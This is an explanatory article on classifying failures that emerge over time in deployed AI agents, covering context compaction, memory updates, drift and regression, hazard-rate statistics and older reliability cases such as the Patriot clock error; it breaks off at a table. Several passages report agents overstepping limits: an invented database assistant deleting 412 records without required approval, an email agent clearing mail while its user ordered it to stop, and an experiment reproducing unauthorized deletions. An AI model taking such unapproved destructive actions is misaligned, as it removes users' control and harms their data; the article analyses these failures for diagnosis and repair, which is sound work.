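# How to classify failures that emerge over time in deployed autonomous agents

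## What counts as a failure that emerges over time

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps. Most current agents are language models with tools and some form of memory, though robots and self-driving vehicles also qualify. Companies increasingly leave agents running for weeks or months, and an agent that works when deployed may later work worse, or just differently, even if nobody changes the model. Classifying these failures is useful to engineers because two agents can make the same mistake for different reasons and need different repairs.

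In an invented case, a company sets an assistant to clean up its customer database. In the first session, an operator types a rule that the assistant must never change the database unless Maria Olsen has approved the change. For five sessions, the assistant finds duplicate records, lists them, asks Olsen and waits for her answer. Its notes grow long, and before the sixth session the software around it replaces them with a summary. The operator then writes "carry on", and the assistant deletes 412 records without asking anyone.

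A language model turns text into text and keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent needs software around the model, called the *harness*. The harness stores notes, assembles the text for each call and runs the tools, in this case a database client. (*Your Agents Are Aging Too*, by Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), instead uses "harness" for the whole deployed agent, including the model.) The *context* is the text the model can see at a given step, and its length is limited. *Memory* is information the harness keeps for later steps, often outside the context. For example, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that writes notes to a file and rereads them after its context is reset.

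*Compaction* shortens the context when it nears its limit. Usually the harness has the model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for this as $\ell(H) \geq \alpha L_{\max}$, where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history in tokens (words or pieces of words), $L_{\max}$ is the model's limit and $\alpha$ is a fraction set by the harness. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values of 90 to 95 per cent for $\alpha$. Any summary leaves something out. Progress on the task tends to survive because it is also in files the agent can reread, but a rule that a user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else. In the database case, the summary kept the duplicates and dropped the rule about Olsen.

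### Why an agent changes when its model does not

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and in most deployments they stay frozen between releases. But the weights are only one of the things on which the next action depends. The instructions, the memory, the tools and the state of the world all matter too, and all of them can move. A formula in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), slightly rearranged to show each part, puts it like this:

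$$a_t \sim f_W\big(P_t,\; r(M_t),\; T_t,\; o_t\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $f_W$ is the model with its fixed weights $W$. $P_t$ denotes the standing instructions, $T_t$ the available tools, and $o_t$ what the agent observes of the world. $M_t$ is everything the harness carries forward from earlier steps, and $r(M_t)$ is the part that reaches the context. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its output, so two runs on identical inputs can differ. This variation is present from the first day, so it does not count as change over time.

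Memory has its own rule of motion, which Zhu and colleagues write as

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

where $H_t$ is the record of session $t$, $U$ is the procedure that writes memory, and $\theta$ covers the settings of that procedure: which model does the writing, with what prompt, and within what word limit.

Two updates are enough to produce the database failure. Before session 4, $M_4$ holds the rule about Olsen and a list of 300 duplicates. In the session the agent finds another 112 and asks for approval but does not get it that day. $U$ appends a record of the session, so $M_5$ contains the rule, 412 duplicates and an open request. The agent's behaviour does not change yet, and in session 5 it asks again and waits. But the added text pushes the notes past their limit, so $U$ summarises instead of appending. $M_6$ omits the rule and the open request, and reads roughly, "Task: remove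 duplicate customer records. 412 found. Next step: delete them." The weights, the standing instructions, the tools and the database have not changed since the day before. Given $M_6$ and the words "carry on", the agent will now probably delete the records.

The damage in the second update came from rewriting old text, not from new information. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) makes this distinction by dividing the input to $U$ into new external input and internal operations that alter the stored state. Compaction is an internal operation, so an agent's behaviour can change even when nothing outside it does.

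The agent's environment also changes. A supplier may rename a field in a tool's output, or customers may begin to ask about a product that did not exist when the developers tested the agent. A difference between the situations in which an agent is tested and those in which it is used is called distributional shift.

### From fault to visible failure

In the database case, an existing weakness made it possible for the rule to be lost, and the deletion came after that loss. Engineers of dependable computer systems have a separate word for each of the three. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines these words in the form that most later work follows. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault*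 is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time until some input or condition activates it and it produces an error. The error stays latent until something detects it. It may lead to further errors, and it becomes a failure only when it reaches the people or systems that use the service.

In the database case, the fault is the harness's design, which keeps a binding rule only in text that compaction may rewrite. The fault was present from the first day but had no effect while the notes were short, and compaction activated it. The error is $M_6$, a memory without the rule, and the failure is the deletion. How long the error takes to cause the failure depends on circumstances that have little to do with the agent. If the operator had gone on holiday after session 5, the error would have stayed in memory until she came back. *Memory in the Age of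 AI Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that an agent need not form, revise and retrieve memories at every step, so a damaged note can also go unread while the agent works on something else.

Some errors never become failures. Avizienis and colleagues give two reasons: redundancy elsewhere in the system may stop an error, or the system may never need the damaged part of its state. An experiment by Wang and colleagues happens to show how often errors became failures in one setting. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission, and then compacted its context. The constraint was missing afterwards in 75 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail without permission in 28 of those 75 (and in two sessions where the constraint had survived). In the other 47 sessions without the constraint, the error stayed latent, and monitoring only the mailbox would not have revealed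 it.

Delay also makes the origin of a failure hard to see. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examined long runs of decision-making agents and found that the first error tends to come early, accuracy per step does not recover afterward, and monitoring final success detects nothing until the whole task has failed. The paper recommends checking individual steps wherever such checks take few resources. Its evidence concerns errors within a run. Errors have more places to persist in an agent that also carries memory from one run to the next, but how much longer they last is a separate empirical question.

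The term *silent failure* has different meanings in the older and newer literature. Avizienis and colleagues (2004) use it for a failure in which the system delivers nothing. Writers on agents use it for a well-formed answer that is wrong and gives no sign of it, which belongs under "unsignaled failures" in the 2004 vocabulary. The newer sense suits agents better, since they rarely stop producing output. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) counts these failures among the hardest that long-lived agents produce, because the outputs continue while their reliability falls, and by the time anyone notices, it may be too late to recover.

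### Drift, degradation, regression and late exposure

Sources use terms for change after deployment loosely, and the definitions here are a synthesis. *Drift* is any change in behaviour from a baseline on the same task, for better or worse. *Degradation* is drift that lowers performance against a fixed standard. Zhu and colleagues describe a coding agent that compresses months of project history into a fixed-size summary and so loses details such as the exact version of a software interface. This is degradation because the agent's code gets worse against a fixed standard. It would not be degradation if the code had stayed the same and users had come to expect more.

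*Agent Drift* (2026) defines drift as a progressive departure from what the designers specified, so the term implies harm. That leaves no name for harmless or beneficial changes, which are common enough to need one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the engineers added context resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the habit had gone. Behaviour had improved from the baseline, and the only drawback was that the harness now contained unnecessary code. Some drift is deliberate. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions and edits its memory so that the agent improves with use. The same kind of operation lost the rule about Olsen. Whether an edit produces an improvement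 or a failure depends on what it keeps, and one can tell only by testing the agent against a standard, because the size of the change doesn't show whether it was harmful.

A *regression* is a drop in performance that follows a particular update. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, to make its answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent write worse code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later, according to the company's account of the episode. A regression starts on a specific date, and there is usually an earlier version to restore. But it may not look sudden from outside. The instruction was one of three changes that reached different groups of users on different schedules, and their combined effect looked to the company like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Willison (2026), a software developer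 who followed the complaints, stressed that all three problems were in the harness, not the models.

*Late exposure* occurs when a fault that was present from the start is activated long after deployment. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, agent software that people can run on their own computers. She told her agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger. According to Yue, whose account Willison reproduces, its size triggered compaction, the instruction disappeared, and the agent kept clearing mail while she typed orders to stop. The agent need not have deteriorated during those weeks, since a test on an equally large inbox on the first day would probably have ended the same way. Yue based her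 diagnosis on little more than the agent's messages, but the experiment by Wang and colleagues, modeled on her case, reproduced the pattern.

These labels can overlap, because drift and degradation describe how behaviour changes, while regression and late exposure describe when the cause arose. The database assistant degraded because of a fault that had been present since deployment. Another of the three Claude Code changes combines the labels differently. On 26 March Anthropic changed the harness to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made it clear reasoning on every later turn as well, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. This was a regression, because an update introduced the fault. But the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which InfoQ (2026) gives as one reason Anthropic's internal tests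 missed it.

A failure emerges over time if the agent once met a standard on some kind of task, later falls short of the same standard, and something in between explains the difference. The cause may be a growing history, the agent's own earlier output, an outside change, or a condition that activates a dormant fault. An agent that gets one task in a hundred wrong in its first week and still does a year later does not qualify, even though its total number of mistakes has grown.

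### Two questions for sorting failures

An analysis of such a failure first identifies the trigger, which is the condition or event that turned a fault into a failure at that moment and no earlier. It then describes the response, starting with the agent's own reaction and followed by the repair that restored correct behaviour. The database assistant's failure was triggered when its notes grew past a limit, and the agent kept working as before. To repair the failure, the company has to restore the records from a backup and move the rule to a place that compaction cannot rewrite.

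Neither answer can be inferred from the other or from the symptom. If the rule had still been in memory but the harness had failed to retrieve it, Olsen's colleagues would have seen the same deletion, and a better summary would not have prevented it. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about memory in general, noting that the same wrong answer can require a fix to how information is written, retrieved or used.

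No standard scheme exists for classifying these failures. Zhu and colleagues come closest to sorting by trigger. They separate failures that grow with accumulated state from those that follow discrete events, but they deal mainly with memory. *Agent Drift* sorts by where the change appears, whether in the agent's grasp of the user's intent, in coordination among several agents, or in new strategies. *Toward Continuous Assurance* sorts by the technical or organisational dependency that broke, and does not claim to be exhaustive. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists ten other schemes with more than 130 failure descriptions in total, and claims that its own five types cover them all, with "entropy accumulation" as the single cause. This is more a reason for suspicion than for confidence, because a cause that fits every failure doesn't help an engineer choose between repairs. Sorting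 by trigger and response together is also a synthesis. It combines the division between accumulation and events from Zhu and colleagues with the chain from fault to failure from the 2004 taxonomy, and its only justification is its usefulness on actual cases.

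## Telling degradation from longer exposure

An agent that runs for longer has more chances to fail, so a growing count of failures does not show that it is getting worse. Suppose an agent has a constant 2 per cent chance of making a serious mistake in each session. Its chance of completing 50 sessions without a serious mistake is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent, so it has about a 64 per cent chance of making at least one. An operator who sees no failures in the first month and one in the second might wrongly conclude that the agent has degraded.

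The same arithmetic applies to the database assistant, which deleted its records in the sixth session. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of failing in each session has an 11 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first six, so the timing of the deletion is weak evidence of degradation. The loss of the rule about Olsen from the assistant's memory is better evidence.

### Constant and rising hazard rates

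Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, has a term for what stays fixed in the first example. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. If it has a constant value $\lambda$, the probability of reaching time $t$ without a failure is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

A 2 per cent chance per session corresponds to $\lambda = -\ln 0.98 \approx 0.0202$, and $S(50)$ is again about 36 per cent. Under this model, past success does not change the risk of failure, so an agent that has completed 40 sessions without failing is as likely to fail in the next session as it was in its first.

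The formula also applies to task length. If an agent completes half of tasks that take 60 minutes, then $\lambda = \ln 2 / 60$, or about 0.0116 per minute. Its success rate is $0.5^2$, or 25 per cent, on 120-minute tasks and 80 per cent on tasks of about 19 minutes ($-\ln 0.8 / \lambda$). Success falls steeply with task length even though the risk per minute is constant.

Degradation would show up as a rising hazard rate on comparable work or as a lower score on matched tasks (the same or equally hard tasks, scored the same way). The work must be comparable because an operator may give an agent harder jobs as trust in it grows. Its hazard rate then rises, even though it would have done just as badly on those jobs when it was first deployed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that classical reliability engineering assumes a known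 distribution of demands, fixed operating conditions and a clear definition of failure, and that agents so far have none of these.

Analysts can estimate a hazard rate without assuming that it is constant. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the model

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \mathbf{X}_i^{T}\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

where $h_i(t)$ is the hazard for agent $i$ at step $t$, $\mathbf{X}_i$ lists the experimental conditions and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ gives their effects. Each step has its own baseline $\alpha_t$, so a baseline that climbs from step to step means a rising hazard. The event in that study is the agent's decision to end an episode of at most 20 steps, which is not the same as failure. For a deployed agent, one could count sessions instead of steps and failures instead of endings, and include the difficulty of each session's work among the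 conditions. Agents that have not failed when the study ends must stay in the data as having survived at least that long, since dropping them would make the group look worse than it is.

### The half-life of an agent

The best-known attempt to fit these models to agents is Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task takes a human. Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, this was 59 minutes. The constant-hazard model predicts that it would succeed 80 per cent of the time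 on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate of that task length was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe the same compounding in longer tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They also found that planning and memory failures made up a larger share of failures on longer tasks. But they lengthened tasks by adding subtasks or combining jobs, so the larger share may be due to harder tasks rather than agents getting worse as they worked.

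In both studies, "longer" means a longer task, not a longer deployment. We therefore can't infer from a half-life of 59 minutes whether an agent does worse in its third month than in its first. At most, the half-life could show whether the risk changes within a task.

Even that turned out to be hard to establish. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The Weibull model is

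$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets the direction of the hazard. At $k = 1$ the hazard is constant, below 1 it falls with time, and above 1 it rises. The estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, against 0.37 for humans.

A lower $k$ raises predicted success on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. If an agent has 50 per cent success at 60 minutes, lowering $k$ from 1 to 0.6 raises its success on two-hour tasks from 25 per cent to 35, but shortens the tasks it can complete with 80 per cent success from 19 minutes to 9. For 99 per cent success, the limit drops from 52 seconds to 3. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and allows tasks about 20 times as long at 99 per cent success, so the data provide little evidence about very high reliability.

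A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the average hazard fall over time even when the hazard of each task is constant, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. A falling hazard therefore doesn't establish that agents become safer as they get further into a task. If half the tasks carry a constant hazard of 1 per cent per minute and half carry 10 per cent, the average starts at 5.5 per cent per minute. By 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, the survivors are mostly attempts at easy ones, and the average is about 1.6 per cent. A company that switches off failing agents can misread its fleet in the same way, because the weakest agents are removed first and the failure rate among the rest falls even though none of them has improved.

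Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects every curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data. In a model where tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ can come from tasks whose own hazards fall at that rate, stay constant or rise. Better measurement of the curve cannot decide between them, but repeated runs of the same task can help. Let $Z$ be a task's difficulty, so that one run succeeds with probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where $k$ now describes the hazard within a single task. If two runs are independent, both succeed with probability

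$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z(2^{1/k}\,t/s)^k}$$

Passing a task twice is therefore as hard as passing one task that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. With a constant hazard ($k = 1$), passing a 30-minute task twice is as hard as passing a 60-minute task once. The equivalent single task is 95 minutes long if $k$ is 0.6 and 42 minutes long if $k$ is 2.

When Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs, no model's 95 per cent interval indicated a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, intervals based on runs from separate batches indicated a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, they did so for three of the five leading models that allowed the test. But when Zhao used only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated, there was no longer evidence of a rising hazard for any of the ten leading models.

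The argument that a decline has not been proven is strong because it rests on a short piece of mathematics. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation, but the step above takes only a minute to check. The argument for a rise is much weaker because it assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and that an hour-long task is like a half-hour task carried on for longer. Difficulty may instead grow faster than the time a human needs. To settle the matter, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths.

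### Comparing a fresh copy with a long-running one

A more direct test for a deployed agent is to give the same fixed set of tasks, or *probes*, to two copies of it. One copy starts with the original instructions and an empty memory, while the other has everything the harness has carried forward over weeks of work. Both use the current model and tools and run in a sandbox so that they cannot damage real data. Testers run each probe several times and restore both copies after each run, so that notes left by one run cannot affect the next. This design is a synthesis, not a standard protocol.

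A score from the day of deployment makes the comparison more informative. If the agent passed 90 per cent of the probes then, four later results would suggest different explanations:

| Fresh copy now | Long-running copy now | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | No degradation on these tasks. More failures in use reflect longer exposure or harder work |
| 90% | 70% | Something in the accumulated memory or context has made the agent worse |
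| 70% | 70% | The model, the tools or the world has changed |
| 70% | 90% | Something outside has changed, and the long-running copy has adapted to it |

A probe must not repeat the information whose loss it is meant to detect. If a probe for the database assistant began by restating that Olsen must approve every change, both copies would ask her and the test would miss the fault. It is better to give the fresh copy the rule in an earlier message, as the operator originally did, and then tell both copies to carry on.

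The tests must also resemble actual use. Both copies would probably have passed in the small inbox where Yue tested her agent and failed in her full inbox. Failure by both would have pointed to late exposure rather than degradation.

Small samples can also mislead. At the usual 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, testers need about 60 independent runs of each copy to detect a drop in success rate from 90 to 70 per cent, and about 200 to detect a drop from 90 to 80. Ten probes before a month of work and ten after it will reveal little except a very large drop.

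### When earlier errors cause new ones

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, though on models doing a very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

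The study used two scores to separate longer exposure from degradation. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake so far, and it must fall over time even if the error rate is constant. At a steady 99 per cent accuracy per turn, it drops below one half at turn 69. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the latest addition was correct, starting from whatever total the model had reached. Longer exposure alone would leave turn accuracy level, but it fell, so the models were getting worse at the same simple operation. Even the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

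The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes it contained. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a controlled share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Adding errors lowered it further. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

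Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They argue that training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and that after a page of wrong answers the most likely continuation is another wrong answer. The hazard rate therefore rises after the first mistake, and an agent may do well for a long time before making several errors in quick succession. An average error rate over the whole run would hide this pattern.

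Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect. That was safe here because the model needed only the latest total to continue. The same remedy could be harmful in the database case, where the rule about Olsen was among the oldest text in the context. Asking models to check their own earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up context and contained errors of their own.

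Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which is the strongest reason for caution about the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right, may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. They also observed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The result covers one family of models and one artificial task, so it does not show that reasoning protects agents in general.

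Evidence from more realistic tasks is thinner. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures in each benchmark resembled self-conditioning. They looked only at failed runs and did not control the histories. An agent may also repeat a bad action for other reasons, such as an unhelpful error message. Tests of accumulated memory, such as AgingBench, and experiments on goal drift measure change over time in tasks less artificial than adding numbers.

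### How much one agent varies from run to run

A difference between two copies means little unless one knows how much a single copy varies. Rabanser and colleagues measured this as part of a wider study of reliability. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. They ran each task five times and computed twelve metrics in four dimensions:

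- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar resources (four metrics).
- **Robustness:** whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions (three metrics).
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures, plus a score that combines both (three metrics).
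- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are (two metrics).

The metric for consistent outcomes gives each task the score $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on that task, and averages the scores over all tasks. An agent that always passes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40 scores 1. An agent that passes each task in three out of five runs scores only 0.04, although its accuracy is also 60 per cent. The second agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Friday, which an operator could easily mistake for degradation.

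Over the 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models became better at estimating their chance of success, and recent ones broke fewer rules, but their outcomes remained inconsistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Each benchmark used only one harness, so other harnesses might give different results.

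This study measures time by model release date, so its results compare newer models with older ones, not the same agent at different times. Slow progress between releases could occur whether agents stay stable after deployment or degrade within a week. The robustness tests are more useful for predicting change, because a renamed field or a failed tool call can occur at any point in a deployment. They show how well an agent would cope with such events, but not how often they happen.

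Rabanser and colleagues also discuss Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which sometimes became hostile or declared its love in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. They suggest that consistency metrics would catch such behaviour, but this would require testing long conversations, since five short runs would all end before the behaviour appeared. They recommend repeating tests at regular intervals and leave reliability over sessions of hours or days to future work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that agents with memory need evaluation for recoverability and governability as well as the original four dimensions.

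### The simulated evidence for drift

*Agent Drift* comes closest to tracking agents throughout deployment, but all of its results come from simulation. Its author, Abhishek Rath, simulated 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance, each with between 5 and 1,847 interactions. The first 20 interactions of each workflow were the baseline for the later ones.

To measure change, Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. Response consistency has a weight of 30 per cent, and tool use and coordination between agents have 25 per cent each. The remaining 20 per cent covers what Rath calls behavioural boundaries: output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. The index uses a moving window of 50 interactions.

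Rath names three types of drift, with an example of each. In *semantic drift*, a financial agent's reports gradually shift from stressing risks to stressing opportunities. In *coordination drift*, an agent that assigns work to other agents begins to favour some of them, which creates bottlenecks. In *behavioural drift*, a compliance agent starts to keep intermediate results in the chat history instead of its memory tool, which clutters its context.

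In the simulations, detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and the index fell faster as the workflows went on. Simulated systems that had drifted completed 50.6 per cent of their tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable ones. These figures would be strong evidence of degradation if they came from deployed agents. But a simulation's results follow from the behaviour its author builds into it, so the median of 73 interactions is not an estimate of when a real agent will begin to drift.

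The figure also depends heavily on the threshold. Rath counts drift as detectable when the index falls below 0.85, but elsewhere the paper uses 0.75 for three windows in a row, and the comparison of success rates uses 0.70. The index starts at about 0.94 and at first loses 0.08 points every 50 interactions. At that pace it would cross 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 119, so the choice of threshold alone could double the time to onset. Some of the interpretation is also strained, because the paper describes behavioural boundaries as the fastest part of the index to degrade and response consistency as the most resilient, although they fell by almost the same amount (46 and 45 per cent).

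Even with real data, the index could fall without any degradation. Most of its measures track how far behavior has moved from the first 20 interactions, so an agent that learned to use a better tool or write shorter answers could score lower despite improving.

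## Sorting failures by their trigger

Comparing a fresh copy of an agent with a long-running one can show that the agent has got worse, but not which condition or event triggered a particular failure. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, because ordinary programs also fail after months of working well, without any change to their code.

### Bugs that appear only under certain conditions

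Engineers commonly sort bugs by how easily they can reproduce them. Weiss, Gautham and colleagues (2021) give the usual definitions in *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*. A *Bohrbug* (after Niels Bohr's orderly model of the atom) appears every time the same well-defined conditions occur, such as when a shop's software miscalculates the bill whenever a customer has no postcode. A *Mandelbug* (after the Mandelbrot set) depends on conditions so complex that the failure looks random, such as when the software loses an order only if two clerks press "save" at the same instant. *Aging-related bugs* are Mandelbugs in which small errors build up while a program runs, such as memory it never releases or rounding errors it carries forward.

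Simple bugs are more common than one might expect. Weiss and colleagues cite a count by Grottke and colleagues of 520 faults in the software of 18 space missions, of which 61.4 per cent were Bohrbugs and 36.5 per cent Mandelbugs. Aging-related bugs made up 4.4 per cent, or about 23 faults. (Weiss and colleagues give this as a share of the Mandelbugs, but no whole number of faults is 4.4 per cent of 190, while 23 out of 520 fits.)

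These categories only partly suit agents. A language model samples its output, so even a simple, permanent fault may cause a failure in three runs out of ten and look like a Mandelbug. The categories also describe how hard a failure is to reproduce, not which condition triggered it. In *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, Chillarege (2011) attributes some of the confusion about the categories to this lack of information about triggers. He used triggers to estimate that Mandelbugs made up roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the bugs in one commercial product, and their share seemed to fall as the product aged.

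The triggers come from a scheme that IBM developed for its own software. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) define a *defect trigger* as a condition that allows a defect to surface. They record it separately from the defect's type, which depends on what the programmer had to correct. For example, a missing check on a value may do no harm until the system has to recover from a crash or is run on new hardware.

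IBM's engineers recorded the triggers of a certain kind of memory-corruption defect in an operating system and found that timing had triggered only 12.4 per cent of them. They had previously thought that timing triggered most of these defects. Boundary conditions were the most common trigger, so inspecting the code for such conditions would find more of the defects than testing it on many kinds of hardware.

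The mix of triggers also changes with time. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, classified 2,770 faults that customers found in a large operating system during its first two years of use. Faults in starting or restarting the system surfaced at once. Incompatibilities with other current products peaked almost a year after release, as customers installed products that had probably not existed when IBM tested the system. Faults that needed a very heavy workload did not appear until the second year. So a program can develop new kinds of failure just because its users start using it in new ways. The study covers one product, and the researchers inferred each trigger from a customer's report, but the reports described the circumstances of the failure in some detail.

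### The Patriot clock error

The best-known aging-related bug was in the Patriot missile-defence system used in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, traces the failure to the way the system kept time.

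The Patriot system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. Because 0.1 has no finite binary form, the computer's 24-bit registers held a value that was slightly too small. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the stored value as $0.1(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$, or just under one part in a million. After $t$ seconds, the converted time was too small by $\varepsilon t$, which is 0.0034 seconds after one hour, 0.0275 after eight hours and 0.3433 after 100 hours.

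By itself this error should have been harmless. To predict where a missile would appear next, the system needed only the time between two radar pulses, at $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the errors in the two readings almost cancel:

$$(1-\varepsilon)t_2 - (1-\varepsilon)t_1 = (1-\varepsilon)(t_2 - t_1)$$

For pulses one second apart, the result is wrong by about a millionth of a second. But engineers had modified the 20-year-old software to cope with fast ballistic missiles. Among other things, they wrote a more accurate conversion, which the program needed in about half a dozen places, and did not insert it in all of them. The system now sometimes subtracted an inaccurate reading from an accurate one:

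$$t_2 - (1-\varepsilon)t_1 = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon t_1$$

The error $\varepsilon t_1$ depends on how long the system has been running, not on the time between pulses.

The radar looked for the missile only inside a predicted region called the range gate. GAO calculates that the gate shifted by 55 metres after eight hours, 137 after 20 and 687 after 100. These distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives for a Scud, the last figure would be about 575 metres. Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. The system lost its target at a shift of 50 per cent, which would occur after about 20 hours. In an eight-hour test, the missile would therefore have been off-centre but still inside the gate.

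The Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. Four days before the attack, the Army's project office warned users about "very long run times". It did not say how long that was, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero.

### Triggering conditions on the road

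The Patriot software contained a mistake, but a system can also fail when every part works as built. *Road vehicles* (2022), a safety standard that engineers usually cite as ISO 21448, covers such cases. It calls the weakness a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that either the specification was inadequate or the technology cannot do what the situation requires. A *triggering condition* is the condition in a driving scenario that activates the weakness and so contributes to dangerous behaviour.

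*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise-control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view. The weakness does not matter until the car follows a slower vehicle around a curve, where the system brakes too late and the car hits the vehicle ahead. It often takes more than one circumstance to trigger a failure. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a missed object includes both the object and whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance.

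The standard calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it can set off the reaction, as *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) explains. The distinction is useful for agents because operators often notice that a failure came soon after an update and assume that the update caused it.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out a weakness in the SOTIF standard's wording. The standard defines triggering conditions by the hazardous behaviour they lead to, so defining hazardous behaviour by its triggering conditions would be circular. Avoiding this requires a separate definition of failure. For an agent, this means specifying what counts as correct work before looking for triggers.

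The paper on the validation tool suite quotes another definition of a triggering condition, which includes only conditions outside the vehicle. That would be too narrow for an agent with memory. The database assistant, for example, deleted 412 records because of what had happened to its own notes.

### Three classes of trigger

The classification used here has three classes. The examples in the table are variations on the database case.

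| Trigger | What sets off the failure | Example |
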